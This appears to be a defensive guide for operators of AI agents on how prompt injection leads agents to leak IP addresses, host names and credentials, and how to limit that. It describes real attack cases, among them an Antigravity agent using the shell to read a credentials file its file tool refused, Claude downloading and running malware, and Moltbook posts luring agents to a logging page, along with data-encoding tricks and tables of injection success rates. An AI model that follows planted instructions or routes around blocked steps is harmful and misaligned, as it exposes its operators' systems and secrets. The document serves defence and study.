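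Here the victim had to paste in a malicious prompt or use a malicious customised version, so the attack differed somewhat from planting text in a web page. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* reports that Anthropic fixed a similar flaw in December 2025 by closing the lookup route out of Claude's code environment, but that a later update had reopened the route by May 2026.

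For an operator worried only about system details, the leak from Claude Code matters more than those from ChatGPT and Claude. A command run in Claude Code returns the host name and operating system of the developer's own computer, while one run in a provider's environment returns those of the provider's machine.

### How little room the details need

System details are short enough to steal through a domain name. An IPv4 address, the ordinary kind, is a 32-bit number that takes at most 15 characters to write out. For example, 203.0.113.25 takes 12.

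Suppose a host named billing-prod-02 runs Alpine Linux 3.22.1 and the agent's user name is invoice-agent. The host name has 15 characters, the operating system name and version have 19, and the user name has 13. The total is 47 characters, or 49 with separators between the three values.

A domain name can have up to 253 characters, split by dots into parts of at most 63. Spaces and most punctuation can cause errors, so an attacker would probably have the agent convert the text to plain letters and digits first. A common method, base32, uses one character for every five bits. At eight bits per character, the 49 characters amount to 392 bits, so they become 79 letters and digits, which fit into two parts of a name. With a 20-character domain on the end, the whole name has about 100 characters, under half the limit. One lookup can carry all three details, with room for the public and private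 addresses too.

Some secrets are also short enough to fit in one lookup, such as a permanent AWS key, which consists of a 20-character identifier and a 40-character secret. Temporary keys from the metadata service also include a token hundreds of characters long, so they would take several lookups.

Limiting the length of web addresses or domain names can slow the theft of whole documents, but it does almost nothing to protect system details, which are short. The details may not need to appear in the link at all. A planted instruction can tell the agent to open one link if the server runs Linux and another if it runs Windows, and the attacker learns the operating system from which link the agent opens.

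### Emails, posts and searches

Email can carry more data than the other ordinary routes, because a message can include whole files. For the supplier agent, leaks by email are also the hardest to recognise, because the agent's job is to reply to strangers. The attacker also doesn't need to run a server or buy a domain.

An email can also reveal an address that the agent never wrote. Its headers list the servers the message passed through, and some mail systems include the machine that first submitted it. If the agent sends mail through a large mail company, the recipient will see that company's server and perhaps 203.0.113.25. If billing-prod-02 delivers its own mail, the recipient's mail server gets 203.0.113.25 directly. An operator can check which addresses the agent's mail reveals by sending a message to an outside account and reading the full headers.

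When an agent posts publicly, the site receives its IP address, but other readers normally get only the text. The attacker therefore relies on the agent to write the information in the post, as the Tenable researcher did on Moltbook. Unlike an email, the post is visible to everyone, and copies may remain after the operator deletes it.

A search query is the weakest route. The search company receives the text and the address of whichever machine sends it, but an attacker normally receives neither. According to Check Point Research, OpenAI has also designed ChatGPT's search so that a specially written query can't leak sensitive parts of a conversation. The search results are more dangerous than the query, because the agent may open a page the attacker wrote. A search tool from an unknown developer calls for more care, because the developer may be able to read every query and record the address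 it came from.

### Software downloads

Like fetching a page, downloading a program reveals the source IP address, and it sometimes reveals more about the system. For example, pip, the usual installer for Python software, includes the operating system and its version in its request headers. If a planted instruction gets the agent to install a package from the attacker's server, the attacker gets these details before the package arrives.

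Running the downloaded program is more dangerous than downloading it. The model has to choose each command the agent runs and might refuse one, but once the program is running, it can read the host name, settings and files itself and send them wherever the network allows. The harness log will include the command that started the program but may not include what the program did afterwards, so the operator also needs a record of the server's network connections.

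Rehberger demonstrated this in 2024 with an early version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. As Willison describes it, a web page contained a plain request to download a "support tool" and start it. Claude downloaded the file, worked out that it had to change the file's permissions, and ran it. The program then connected the computer to a server from which Rehberger could control it.

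Newer safeguards have not closed this route. In August 2026, Willison reported another of Rehberger's attacks, on Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic check decides whether a command may run. The attack involved a downloaded archive and, according to Rehberger, worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the automatic check blocked the command.

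### A second agent or browser

Some agents give part of their work to another agent or control a browser. The second program has its own tools and log, and may run on a different machine. If billing-prod-02 used a browser hosted by another company, an attacker's site would get the hosting company's IP address. Removing the fetch tool from the first agent achieves little if it can still have the second program open a page.

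A browser can also send data without appearing to submit anything. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but according to Willison, Rehberger found in 2025 that it didn't ask before typing into a page that sent the text as it was typed. An instruction planted on GitHub made Operator copy the user's private email address from another site into such a page. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so the page would have recorded an OpenAI IP address, but the email address still identified the user.

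PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a more complicated case from November 2025. Antigravity's main agent, which ran on Google's model Gemini, could start a second agent to operate a browser. PromptArmor wrote a guide to connecting some accounting software, hid instructions in it in one-point type and asked Antigravity to follow the guide. The main agent then did the following:

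1. It collected pieces of the user's code and tried to open a file of AWS credentials.
2. Antigravity's file-reading tool refused, because a default setting protected the file.
3. The agent displayed the file with a shell command instead, which the setting didn't prevent.
4. It put the code and credentials into a web address and told the browser agent to open it.
5. The browser agent checked the site against its allowlist, found it there and opened the page.

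The site was webhook.site, where anyone can create a web address and see the requests sent to it. Google had included it in the default allowlist. PromptArmor had accepted Antigravity's recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and had turned on the browser feature. If the browser ran on the developer's own computer, the log at webhook.site would have contained the developer's IP address along with the credentials. Willison describes a similar leak through a permitted domain in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026).

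Turning off the browser would not have stopped every leak from Antigravity. PromptArmor found three others that didn't use the browser, and Embrace The Red describes one through the ordinary page-fetching tool, which ran without approval. An operator has to close every route the agent can reach, because the model may try another when one fails, as it did with the protected file.

PromptArmor didn't formally report the flaw, because Google had already listed leaks of this kind as known issues that it was working to fix. In a description quoted by a commenter on the forum Hacker News, Google wrote about the agent's access to sensitive files that "there's no enforcement". Google has since let administrators restrict the browser agent to a list of web addresses, but the list doesn't apply to Antigravity's other tools, according to Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*. In June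 2026, Odson and Morris got their API key out through an image, without opening the browser to send it.

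## Judge how likely the leak is

An injected instruction leaks information only if someone plants it, the agent reads it and the model follows it. Published figures usually cover just one of these steps, so a high figure can accompany a very small risk. A model that follows half of the injected instructions it reads will leak nothing if it never reads one. Even a rate of one in fifty is a problem, though, if the agent reads a mailbox that receives hundreds of them.

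### How often people plant such instructions

In April 2026, Google's threat intelligence researchers reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They first looked for typical phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Google's model Gemini to check whether each passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed the remaining passages. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection contain many examples of it.

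Most of the genuine instructions were pranks, advertisements for a business, advice on how to summarise the page, or attempts to keep AI agents away. Google found only a few that tried to steal data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describes one that told the AI to email the attacker the computer's password file, the contents of a folder for login keys, and the system's IP address.

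On modern Linux the password file lists user accounts but not their passwords, so from these items together an attacker would learn where the machine is and which usernames to try, and might get a key to it or to other machines. But Google describes the text as a website author's experiment, and found few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025. SecurityWeek refers to several websites with text requesting IP addresses and credentials, although Google showed only one.

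Google also repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The malicious category also includes instructions to delete the user's files, and Google didn't say how much of the increase came from attempted theft.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 edition, for 3,963 phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, some of them in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Searches of two scanning services, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

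The table lists what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Could it reveal an address or system details? |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | Rarely |
| Stop the AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | No |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | Sometimes, by making the agent connect to another server |
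| Unclear | 2,632 | Unknown |
| Improve the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 | Rarely |
| Steal data | 13 | Possibly |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft were requests for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and four were requests for secrets. Khodayari and colleagues have no category for host names, operating systems or IP addresses.

The row on identifying AI visitors matters more for IP addresses. It includes 598 traps for bots on only 41 pages, and some of these traps tell the agent to contact an outside server. Khodayari and colleagues count the traps as defensive, but contacting the server reveals the agent's IP address whatever the site owner's motive.

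In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. These operators can already log the IP address of any agent that reads the page, and the injection adds evidence that the visitor at that address is an AI agent. The other 19.4% were in places such as job listings and comments on somebody else's site. The people who wrote those get an address only if an agent does something further, such as opening a link.

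Both searches probably missed a lot. They relied on known phrases and didn't cover email. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a site can show the planted text only to AI agents while showing the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

The data is also at least nine months old, and criminals have become more interested in these attacks since. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. Thieves who want money have no particular reason to ask for a host name, but an agent that opens a payment page still reveals its IP address.

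### How often an agent meets one

In the part of Common Crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across one roughly every four months. At most ten pages, or one in 120 million, contained an attempted theft, so the same agent would need more than 300 years to find one.

An agent's exposure depends on which sites it visits. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job listings, shopping and web hosting had high rates even among some of the popular sites. An agent that compares products in small online shops will therefore encounter more injections than one that reads national newspapers.

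What the agent reads also depends on its fetch tool. Slightly more than half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the lines of information a server sends with a page. A tool that gives the model only a page's text would leave these out, but it might still include text that the author had hidden from people, for example by matching its colour to the background.

Averages for the web are almost no help in judging the risk to the supplier agent, because its job is to read whatever arrives. It will read every instruction that anyone emails to it, except those the spam filter removes, and an attacker targeting this company needs only one message.

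Social networks for agents can be worse than either. When the Tenable researcher posted in Moltbook's main forum, three spam replies appeared immediately. One told the researcher's supposed agent to install a program, and another told it to run a command that would contact an outside service. The third asked for a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent that followed either of the first two instructions would have revealed at least its source address.

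A particular post on Moltbook could still be hard for agents to find, because spam quickly pushed it down the list of new posts. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* says in one place that a post stayed near the top for less than a minute, and in another that it remained visible for five to ten minutes. By default, agents checked in every 30 minutes, so an agent that looked only at the newest posts would have had between a 3% and a 33% chance of seeing any one of them.

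### What happened on Moltbook

Zenity, an AI security company, wanted to find out how many agents were really active on Moltbook and whether a stranger could direct them. Its researchers posted links to a page they controlled, which logged the IP address of every visitor. The experiment was therefore a close test, on other people's agents, of whether an agent can be led to reveal its IP address by connecting to a page.

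The first post, which read somewhat like a prompt injection, received five upvotes, a few comments and some visits. When the researchers posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for duplicate content. A reworded version got no upvotes or comments. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new wording was worse or fewer agents had happened to see it.

To separate the two, they built a copy of Moltbook's list of new posts on their own server and replaced one post with a text they wanted to test. They had several of their own agents read the copy. The agents used GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models, which seemed popular with OpenClaw users at the time. For each text, the researchers noted whether an agent ignored it, upvoted it, commented on it or followed the link.

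The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections. They skipped posts that looked like spam, and sometimes downvoted them. Non-English posts also did much worse. The successful posts told a story, for example about someone who had inspected a network of agents and wanted to share the findings. Ending with an open question helped, as did mentioning things already in the agents' instructions, such as settings and scheduled check-ins.

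The researchers then returned to the real site. They posted about an invented "agent mesh" that would help agents work together, and generated many variations of the post to avoid further suspensions. Moltbook limited each account to one post every 30 minutes, or every two hours for a new account, so they used several accounts, which also upvoted each other's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity.

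In less than a week, the page recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries. Of these addresses, 468 were in the United States and 72 in Germany. Other agents also began publishing their own versions of the posts.

These posts worked without telling agents to ignore earlier instructions. Owners had connected their agents to Moltbook to read posts and take part, and opening an interesting link is an ordinary way to do that. A filter for typical injection phrases would probably have missed the posts. The two searches of Common Crawl probably would have too, since they looked for the kind of wording that did badly in Zenity's tests.

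It is less clear how many agents Zenity reached. Zenity reports "over 1,000 unique agents", but the log contained IP addresses. An agent on a home connection may have had two addresses during the week, while all the agents in one office would probably have shared one. Some addresses may also have belonged to AI companies whose servers opened the link for an agent.

Some of the visitors may not have been agents. People can read Moltbook and could have clicked the link, and search engines and security scanners also follow links in public posts. Zenity says it recorded only agents that followed its links, but doesn't explain how it distinguished them from other visitors.

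Zenity is more cautious in its conclusion than in its results, referring to "hundreds" of active agents, and doesn't explain the difference. Hundreds seems the safer figure to quote, and is still a lot of machines to reveal their addresses to a stranger within a week. Zenity considers its count a lower bound because so few agents had a chance to see each post, but that reasoning doesn't account for visitors who weren't agents.

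The experiment doesn't give a compliance rate either, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and didn't open the link. The same log could have come from a model that opens almost every link or one that opens very few. The agents were also unusually exposed, because their owners had chosen to let them talk to strangers.

Tenable's smaller test, also on Moltbook, comes closest to a field test of whether agents disclose system information in what they write. The researcher asked agents about their computers in one experiment and posted a command for them to run in another. Tenable reports "minimal success" for the two experiments together and gives no counts. A friendly interview worked better. After several attempts, the researcher got apparently genuine answers about the agents' owners and what the agents liked about Moltbook.

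Zenity and Tenable both had more success with conversation than with commands. Tenable's replies are weak evidence, because the researcher was posing as an agent and couldn't tell which of the others were also people posing as agents. But it makes sense that an agent would open a link more readily than run a stranger's command, since browsing is one of its normal functions.

### How often models comply in tests

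In a test, researchers know how many times a model read a planted instruction, so they can calculate a rate. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found on the web. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 attempts.

Overall, the 13 models followed the planted instruction 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Code shows, for example, that a passage is invisible to human readers, which plain text does not. Small models followed the instruction 8% of the time when they received plain text.

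The two lowest rates slightly understate the risk. The complete response was often too long for a model to process, and 25.8% of those attempts ended in an error, as did 20.3% of attempts with HTML code. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's reply doesn't prove that the attack failed.

None of the models in this test had tools, so they could write the random numbers or the story that an injection asked for, but they couldn't open a link or look up a host name. The test also used injections as people had written them, and many were crude. Someone attacking a particular company would probably write a better one.

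PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents against attacks by specialists. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones it had studied in real products. The attacks' aims included stealing data, locking files for ransom and changing systems without permission. The table gives results for some of the 22 models listed in November 2026, with the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

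| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2, but the difference between either of them and Kimi K3.1 Pro is real. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could make a successful attack several times more likely. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and designed the test to defeat the best models, so the success rates it reports are probably higher than an average attacker would achieve.

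Developers tend to report lower attack success rates. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads email or web pages.

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 vary with the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. PromptArmor's rate for Opus 5 was 10.0%. All three results could be accurate because the attacks and tasks differed.

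The true success rate could also be above zero, even though Anthropic saw no successes. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, the rate could be as high as 2.3% and Anthropic would still have had a 5% chance of that result.

Claude Opus 5.5 seems about as resistant as its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on each prompt injection test, but also that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

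Persistent attackers can succeed more often than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a public contest in which people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and succeeded at least once against every model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to set out an adaptive test method, in which the tester changes the attack according to how the model responds, as a real attacker would.

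The percentages above combine attacks with many different aims, so none of them is the rate at which agents reveal an IP address or system details. A model may treat those aims differently. A request for passwords is plainly suspicious, but a supposed IT department's request for the operating system version could seem reasonable.

These rates are probably too low for attacks that only need the agent to connect to the attacker's server. If an agent opens the attacker's page but refuses to send back an API key, a test of data theft would presumably count the attack as a failure, even though the agent has revealed its IP address.

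### Estimates for three kinds of agent

The table combines the evidence for three agents, each of which runs its tools on its owner's machine and uses one of the better models. The judgements are rough because nobody has measured all three steps on the same agent.

| Agent | How often it meets planted instructions | Disclosure by connecting | Disclosure by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads ordinary websites | A few times a year at 1,000 pages a day, almost never to steal data | Certain, but to sites that mostly don't care | Very unlikely |
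| Answers email from strangers | Whenever someone sends one | Near certain if its job includes opening links, otherwise likely with a good pretext | Perhaps 2% to 10% for each skilled attempt |
| Takes part in a social network for agents | Possibly every day | Likely within weeks | Unlikely for each post, but there are many posts |

Suppose skilled attackers send the supplier agent 20 emails in a year asking for the server's host name and network settings. At PromptArmor's rates, an agent using Claude Fable 5.2 would be expected to comply with two of them, and one using Kimi K3.1 Pro with ten. An agent using Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to comply about once every two years. Twenty skilled attempts would be a lot for a small company, and most criminals' emails would be cruder than PromptArmor's attacks.

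The choice of model has much less effect on whether the public address leaks. If the agent's job includes opening linked invoices, the first of the 20 emails will probably reveal it. To prevent that, the company would have to change the agent's job or how the agent connects to the internet.

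## Limit what the agent can read about its own system

An agent can't reveal system information it can't read. If the supplier agent can't find its host name anywhere, a request for it will fail even if the agent tries to comply, whereas a more resistant model only makes the agent less likely to comply.

The restriction has to cover every tool and every program those tools start. In PromptArmor's test, Antigravity's agent used the shell to get around a block on its file-reading tool. Telling the model not to read something is even weaker than blocking one tool, because an attacker can plant an instruction to read it.

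### Run the agent in a container or virtual machine

A container has its own files, list of running programs and network settings, but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel as well.

Suppose the company moves its agent into a container on billing-prod-02, gives the container the host name "worker" and runs the agent as a user called "agent" without administrator rights. Commands for the host name and user name then return "worker" and "agent". The operating system version comes from the container's image, the set of files it starts from, so a Debian container on an Alpine server reports Debian. The operator should set the host name explicitly, because a Docker container that uses the host's network normally takes the host's name too.

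The whole agent should run inside the container. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file tools run directly on the host.

The container should include only the folders the agent needs. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends making them read-only where possible and lists files to leave out, such as private keys, saved Git passwords and the .env files where developers keep API keys. A neutral path such as /workspace hides the name of the user or customer. But on Linux, the container's list of mounted folders usually shows the original path on the host, so the host folder needs a neutral name too.

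The agent can still read the host's kernel version, which often includes the name of the Linux distribution or cloud provider. A virtual machine hides this. According to Anthropic, Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Another option is gVisor, which handles most of the requests a container would otherwise send to the host's kernel. It barely slows pure calculation, but work that constantly opens and closes files can take 10 to 200 times as long. This might make a coding agent unusable, though it would hardly affect an agent that processes invoices.

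Containers disrupt ordinary work mainly when they lack programs the agent needs. This is easy to fix for the supplier agent, which may need only a PDF reader, but coding agents need compilers and many other tools. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a compromise for agents in its automated workflows. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the whole host file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. The tools installed on the host keep working, but the agent can read any sensitive folder that nobody covered.

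An operator can also run the agent's commands on an AI provider's machines. OpenAI's *Shell* describes containers that run Debian 12, with no administrator rights and no internet access by default. A planted command that runs there reveals nothing about billing-prod-02, but the company has to upload any files the agent works on.

### Start with an empty environment

A program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, including any API keys. According to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, commands run by its coding agent, Codex, inherit every variable by default except those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. This filter removes most AWS keys but leaves DATABASE_URL, a common name for a variable that contains a database's address and password, and ordinary system details such as the user name.

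A list of permitted variables is safer. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows how to start Codex's commands with no inherited variables and add back only the necessary ones. The supplier agent probably needs PATH, which tells the system where to find programs, HOME, which gives the user's folder, and the address of a proxy. If the operator leaves out a necessary variable, a command will fail, often with a message that it can't find a program or certificate, so it is best to run the agent's normal tasks after each change.

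Cleaning the environment of each command leaves the harness's own environment unchanged. On Linux, a program can usually read the environment variables of other programs that run under the same user. If the harness holds the key to the language model and runs under the same user as the agent's shell commands, a command can get the key from the harness. The harness therefore needs to run under a different user, or the key needs to be stored outside the harness.

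Removing credentials from an agent's environment does not remove secrets stored in files. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a wrapper that removes credentials from Claude Code's environment and a sandbox that limits which files its shell commands can read. It warns that the agent's file-reading tool can still show a secret stored inside the project.

Cloud services for agents differ in how they treat these settings. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, ordinary variables in Codex's cloud version last for the whole task, but secrets are available only to the setup scripts. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts. A setup script that copied a secret into a file would presumably defeat this protection. Anthropic's cloud environments have no separate store for secrets, and Anthropic tells users not to put API keys in the variables.

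### Let a proxy hold the credentials

The supplier agent has to log in to a mailbox and a language model, so the company can't simply delete those credentials. It can give them to a proxy, a program outside the container that forwards the agent's requests:

1. The agent sends a request without a key, or with a placeholder.
2. The proxy checks that the destination is one for which it holds a key.
3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request.
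4. The destination's reply goes back to the agent through the proxy.

In OpenAI's hosted shell, the model sees a name such as $API_KEY, and a separate program substitutes the real value only for approved domains. GitHub keeps the key for the language model in one container and the keys for other tools in another, so the agent's own container holds none of these keys.

A proxy that adds keys to HTTPS requests has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, so the agent's programs must trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs will report certificate errors until someone configures them to trust it. For email, it is simpler to run the tool outside the container. The agent supplies the recipient and the text, and a service that holds the password sends the message.

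An attacker who hijacks the agent can still misuse the mailbox through the proxy, but can't steal the password and use it later from another machine. The proxy should also check replies for the key, because some sites send back the headers of a request, which contain it.

Some keys may have to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes that code written by the agent can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI. OpenAI limits the damage by making that key work only for that connection. The company running the agent should similarly restrict any key that it can't move out of the sandbox.

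### Block the metadata service

Besides temporary keys, the metadata service returns the server's private address and its user data exactly as the administrator wrote it, according to AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance*. User data is often a start-up script, and if the administrator typed a password into it, the agent can read that password.

If nothing on billing-prod-02 uses the service, the company should switch it off. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* warns that software that relies on the service will then stop working. A program that only needs to know the server's region can get it from an environment variable instead. If the server doesn't need a role, removing it leaves no temporary keys to steal.

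If other software on the server needs the service, the company can require version 2 and set the hop limit to 1. The hop limit is how many network steps the reply containing the session token can travel. At 1, the reply reaches programs on the server but expires before it reaches a container on a separate virtual network. The limit applies only to that reply, so it doesn't help if the server still accepts version 1 requests, which don't need a token.

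The default hop limit depends on the image the server starts from. AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* gives it as 1, but according to AWS's *IMDSv2*, servers that start from the Amazon Linux 2023 image get a limit of 2 so that containers can use the service. An operator should check the setting on the actual server.

Even a limit of 1 doesn't protect every container. *ECS on EC2* (2025), by the security company Latacora, tested it on ECS, Amazon's service for running containers, in three network modes.

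| Network mode | Could the container read the metadata? | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge (a virtual network inside the server) | No | The hop limit, or a firewall rule on the server |
| awsvpc (the container has its own network interface) | Yes | A setting called ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS |
| Host (the container uses the server's network) | Yes | A setting that also prevents the container from using its own role |

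AWS recommends the awsvpc network mode, so a company that follows this advice and relies on the hop limit would leave the metadata service open. Security groups, AWS's usual firewall rules, can't block access to it either. Latacora also describes an attack called ECScape, in which a malicious container gets the server's keys from the metadata service, impersonates Amazon's management software and collects the keys of every other container on that server.

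### Remove the shell tool

The agent needs the shell to read most of the information it could reveal about billing-prod-02. If the company uses the shell only to extract text from PDF invoices, it can replace the shell with a tool that accepts an attachment and returns the text. The agent then can't look up the host name, installed software or network settings. Codex has a setting that turns off its shell tool.

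The replacement tool also needs limits, because one that accepts any file path could return the contents of a settings file, as OpenClaw's file-reading tool could. The agent could also no longer improvise. For example, it would have to send the bookkeeper an invoice in an unusual format that it might otherwise have converted with a few commands.

A coding agent needs a shell to do its job, but Argus could add a layer of protection by checking the agent's actions in the Linux kernel against the user's request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks in tests with four models, while the agents still completed at least 96.8% of their legitimate work. Roughly a quarter of the attacks got through, so Argus can't replace the container. It may also protect system details less well than passwords, because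 programmers look up version numbers all the time.

### Strip system details from errors and tool results

An agent without a shell can still learn about its system by accident. An error message from a Python program usually lists file paths, and one from a failed database connection often includes the database's private address. Some harnesses also put the operating system and working folder into the model's instructions at the start of every task.

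The harness can replace known values before the model reads them, for example by changing 10.0.4.17 to "internal address". It can write the original message to a log outside the container for the company's staff. Replacement works well for distinctive values such as billing-prod-02, but replacing a common word such as "agent" would garble ordinary text.

Error messages can omit addresses, but they shouldn't be removed altogether. OpenAI advises developers to keep the output of failed commands so that the model can work out how to recover. A message such as "Connection to the database timed out" is enough for that, without the database's address.

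The filter is easy to evade if the agent has a shell, because a command can encode the host name before printing it. The generic host name is more reliable because it doesn't need to be filtered.

Other software can also add details that the agent has never read. Mail programs often include the sending machine's host name in a message's hidden ID. If the company moves the mail tool out of the container and back onto billing-prod-02, every email could reveal the real host name. The company should send a test message and read its headers, or set the host name the mail program uses.

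### Hide the source address separately

None of these steps hides the server's IP address, 203.0.113.25. The container's traffic normally leaves through the server's own connection, so an attacker's site still gets that address when the agent opens a link. A proxy on billing-prod-02 hides the keys from the agent, but its requests come from the same address.

To hide the address, the company has to send the traffic out from somewhere else. The table compares the main ways of doing so.

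| Outbound route | What the attacker's site gets | Who can still connect the visit to the company | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider's fetch tool | The provider's address | The provider | Can't open the company's internal pages |
| Search results from a cache | Nothing | The search provider | Can't open a new link from an email |
| Gateway for the whole company | The gateway's address | The network provider, and anyone if public records name the company | If a site blocks one agent, it blocks everyone |
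| Small rented server used only as a proxy | That server's address | The hosting company | Some sites reject data-centre addresses |
| Commercial VPN | An address that strangers also use | The VPN company, which sees every destination | Sites block these addresses most often |

Codex uses cached search by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that results come from an index OpenAI maintains instead of from live pages, mainly to reduce exposure to prompt injection. Because of this, a search also doesn't reveal the developer's IP address to the sites in the results. Tools from other companies need a separate check, because OpenAI's agents connect to some of them from OpenAI's servers and to others from the developer's environment.

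A small rented server is probably the best choice for the supplier agent. An attacker who floods the server with traffic may stop the agent from opening links, but the rest of billing-prod-02 keeps running. The company can then replace the server to get a new address, although the agent will reveal that one too when it opens the next malicious link. Frequent address changes also cause trouble with suppliers whose invoice sites admit only known addresses.

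Hiding the IP address prevents the attacker from finding the machine, but the attacker can still confirm that an agent reads the mail. The attacker also learns when someone opened the link and, if the link was unique to one email, which mailbox it was opened from.

Programs can bypass the proxy by accident. Anthropic notes that some ignore the usual proxy settings, as does the fetch function built into Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. The company should therefore let the container connect only to the proxy. A program that ignores the settings then fails to connect instead of revealing the address 203.0.113.25. The proxy can also restrict which sites the agent reaches.

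Sharing an address makes incidents harder to trace. If ten agents use 198.51.100.20 and a website's operator complains about one of them, the address doesn't identify which agent it was. The proxy should record the agent, destination and time of each request. GitHub keeps similar records at its firewall and at the programs that hold its keys, so staff can reconstruct what an agent did.

### The inventory before and after

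The table shows the result if the company has taken every step on billing-prod-02. It covers the system with and without the shell because some operators can't remove the shell.

| Item | Before | After, with a shell | After, without a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credentials | Temporary keys to the server's role | None | None |
| Environment variables | All of them, including keys | PATH, HOME and the proxy's address | Not readable |
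| Public source address | 203.0.113.25 | 198.51.100.20 | 198.51.100.20 |
| Operating system | Alpine 3.22.1 | Debian 12, plus the host's kernel version | Not readable |
| Installed software | Everything on the server | Only what is in the container | Not readable |
| Model, harness and tools | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| User name | invoice-agent | agent | Not readable |
| File paths | Real folders on the server | /workspace and the container's own folders | At most /workspace |
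| Host name | billing-prod-02 | worker | Not readable |
| Request headers | The fetch tool's name and version | The same, unless the proxy changes them | The same, unless the proxy changes them |
| Private address | 10.0.4.17 | None | None |

The agent could still learn about its system from the mail archive. If the company's IT staff once emailed the invoice mailbox about maintenance on billing-prod-02, the agent can find the real host name there, and perhaps a password. The company can limit the agent to the conversation it is answering, but then the agent can't look up what a supplier wrote last year.

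## Limit where the agent can connect and send

Even if the agent finds the server's real host name in the mail archive, the company can prevent a leak by limiting where the agent can connect and what it can send. These limits can also protect the IP address, because an attacker's server can only log connections that reach it.

| Control | Does it stop disclosure by connecting? | Does it stop disclosure by content? | What stops working |
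|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Yes | Yes, except through the agent's replies | Anything that needs a live page |
| Allowlist enforced by a proxy | Yes, unless an attacker runs a permitted site | Not if strangers can store data on a permitted site | Any site nobody thought to list |
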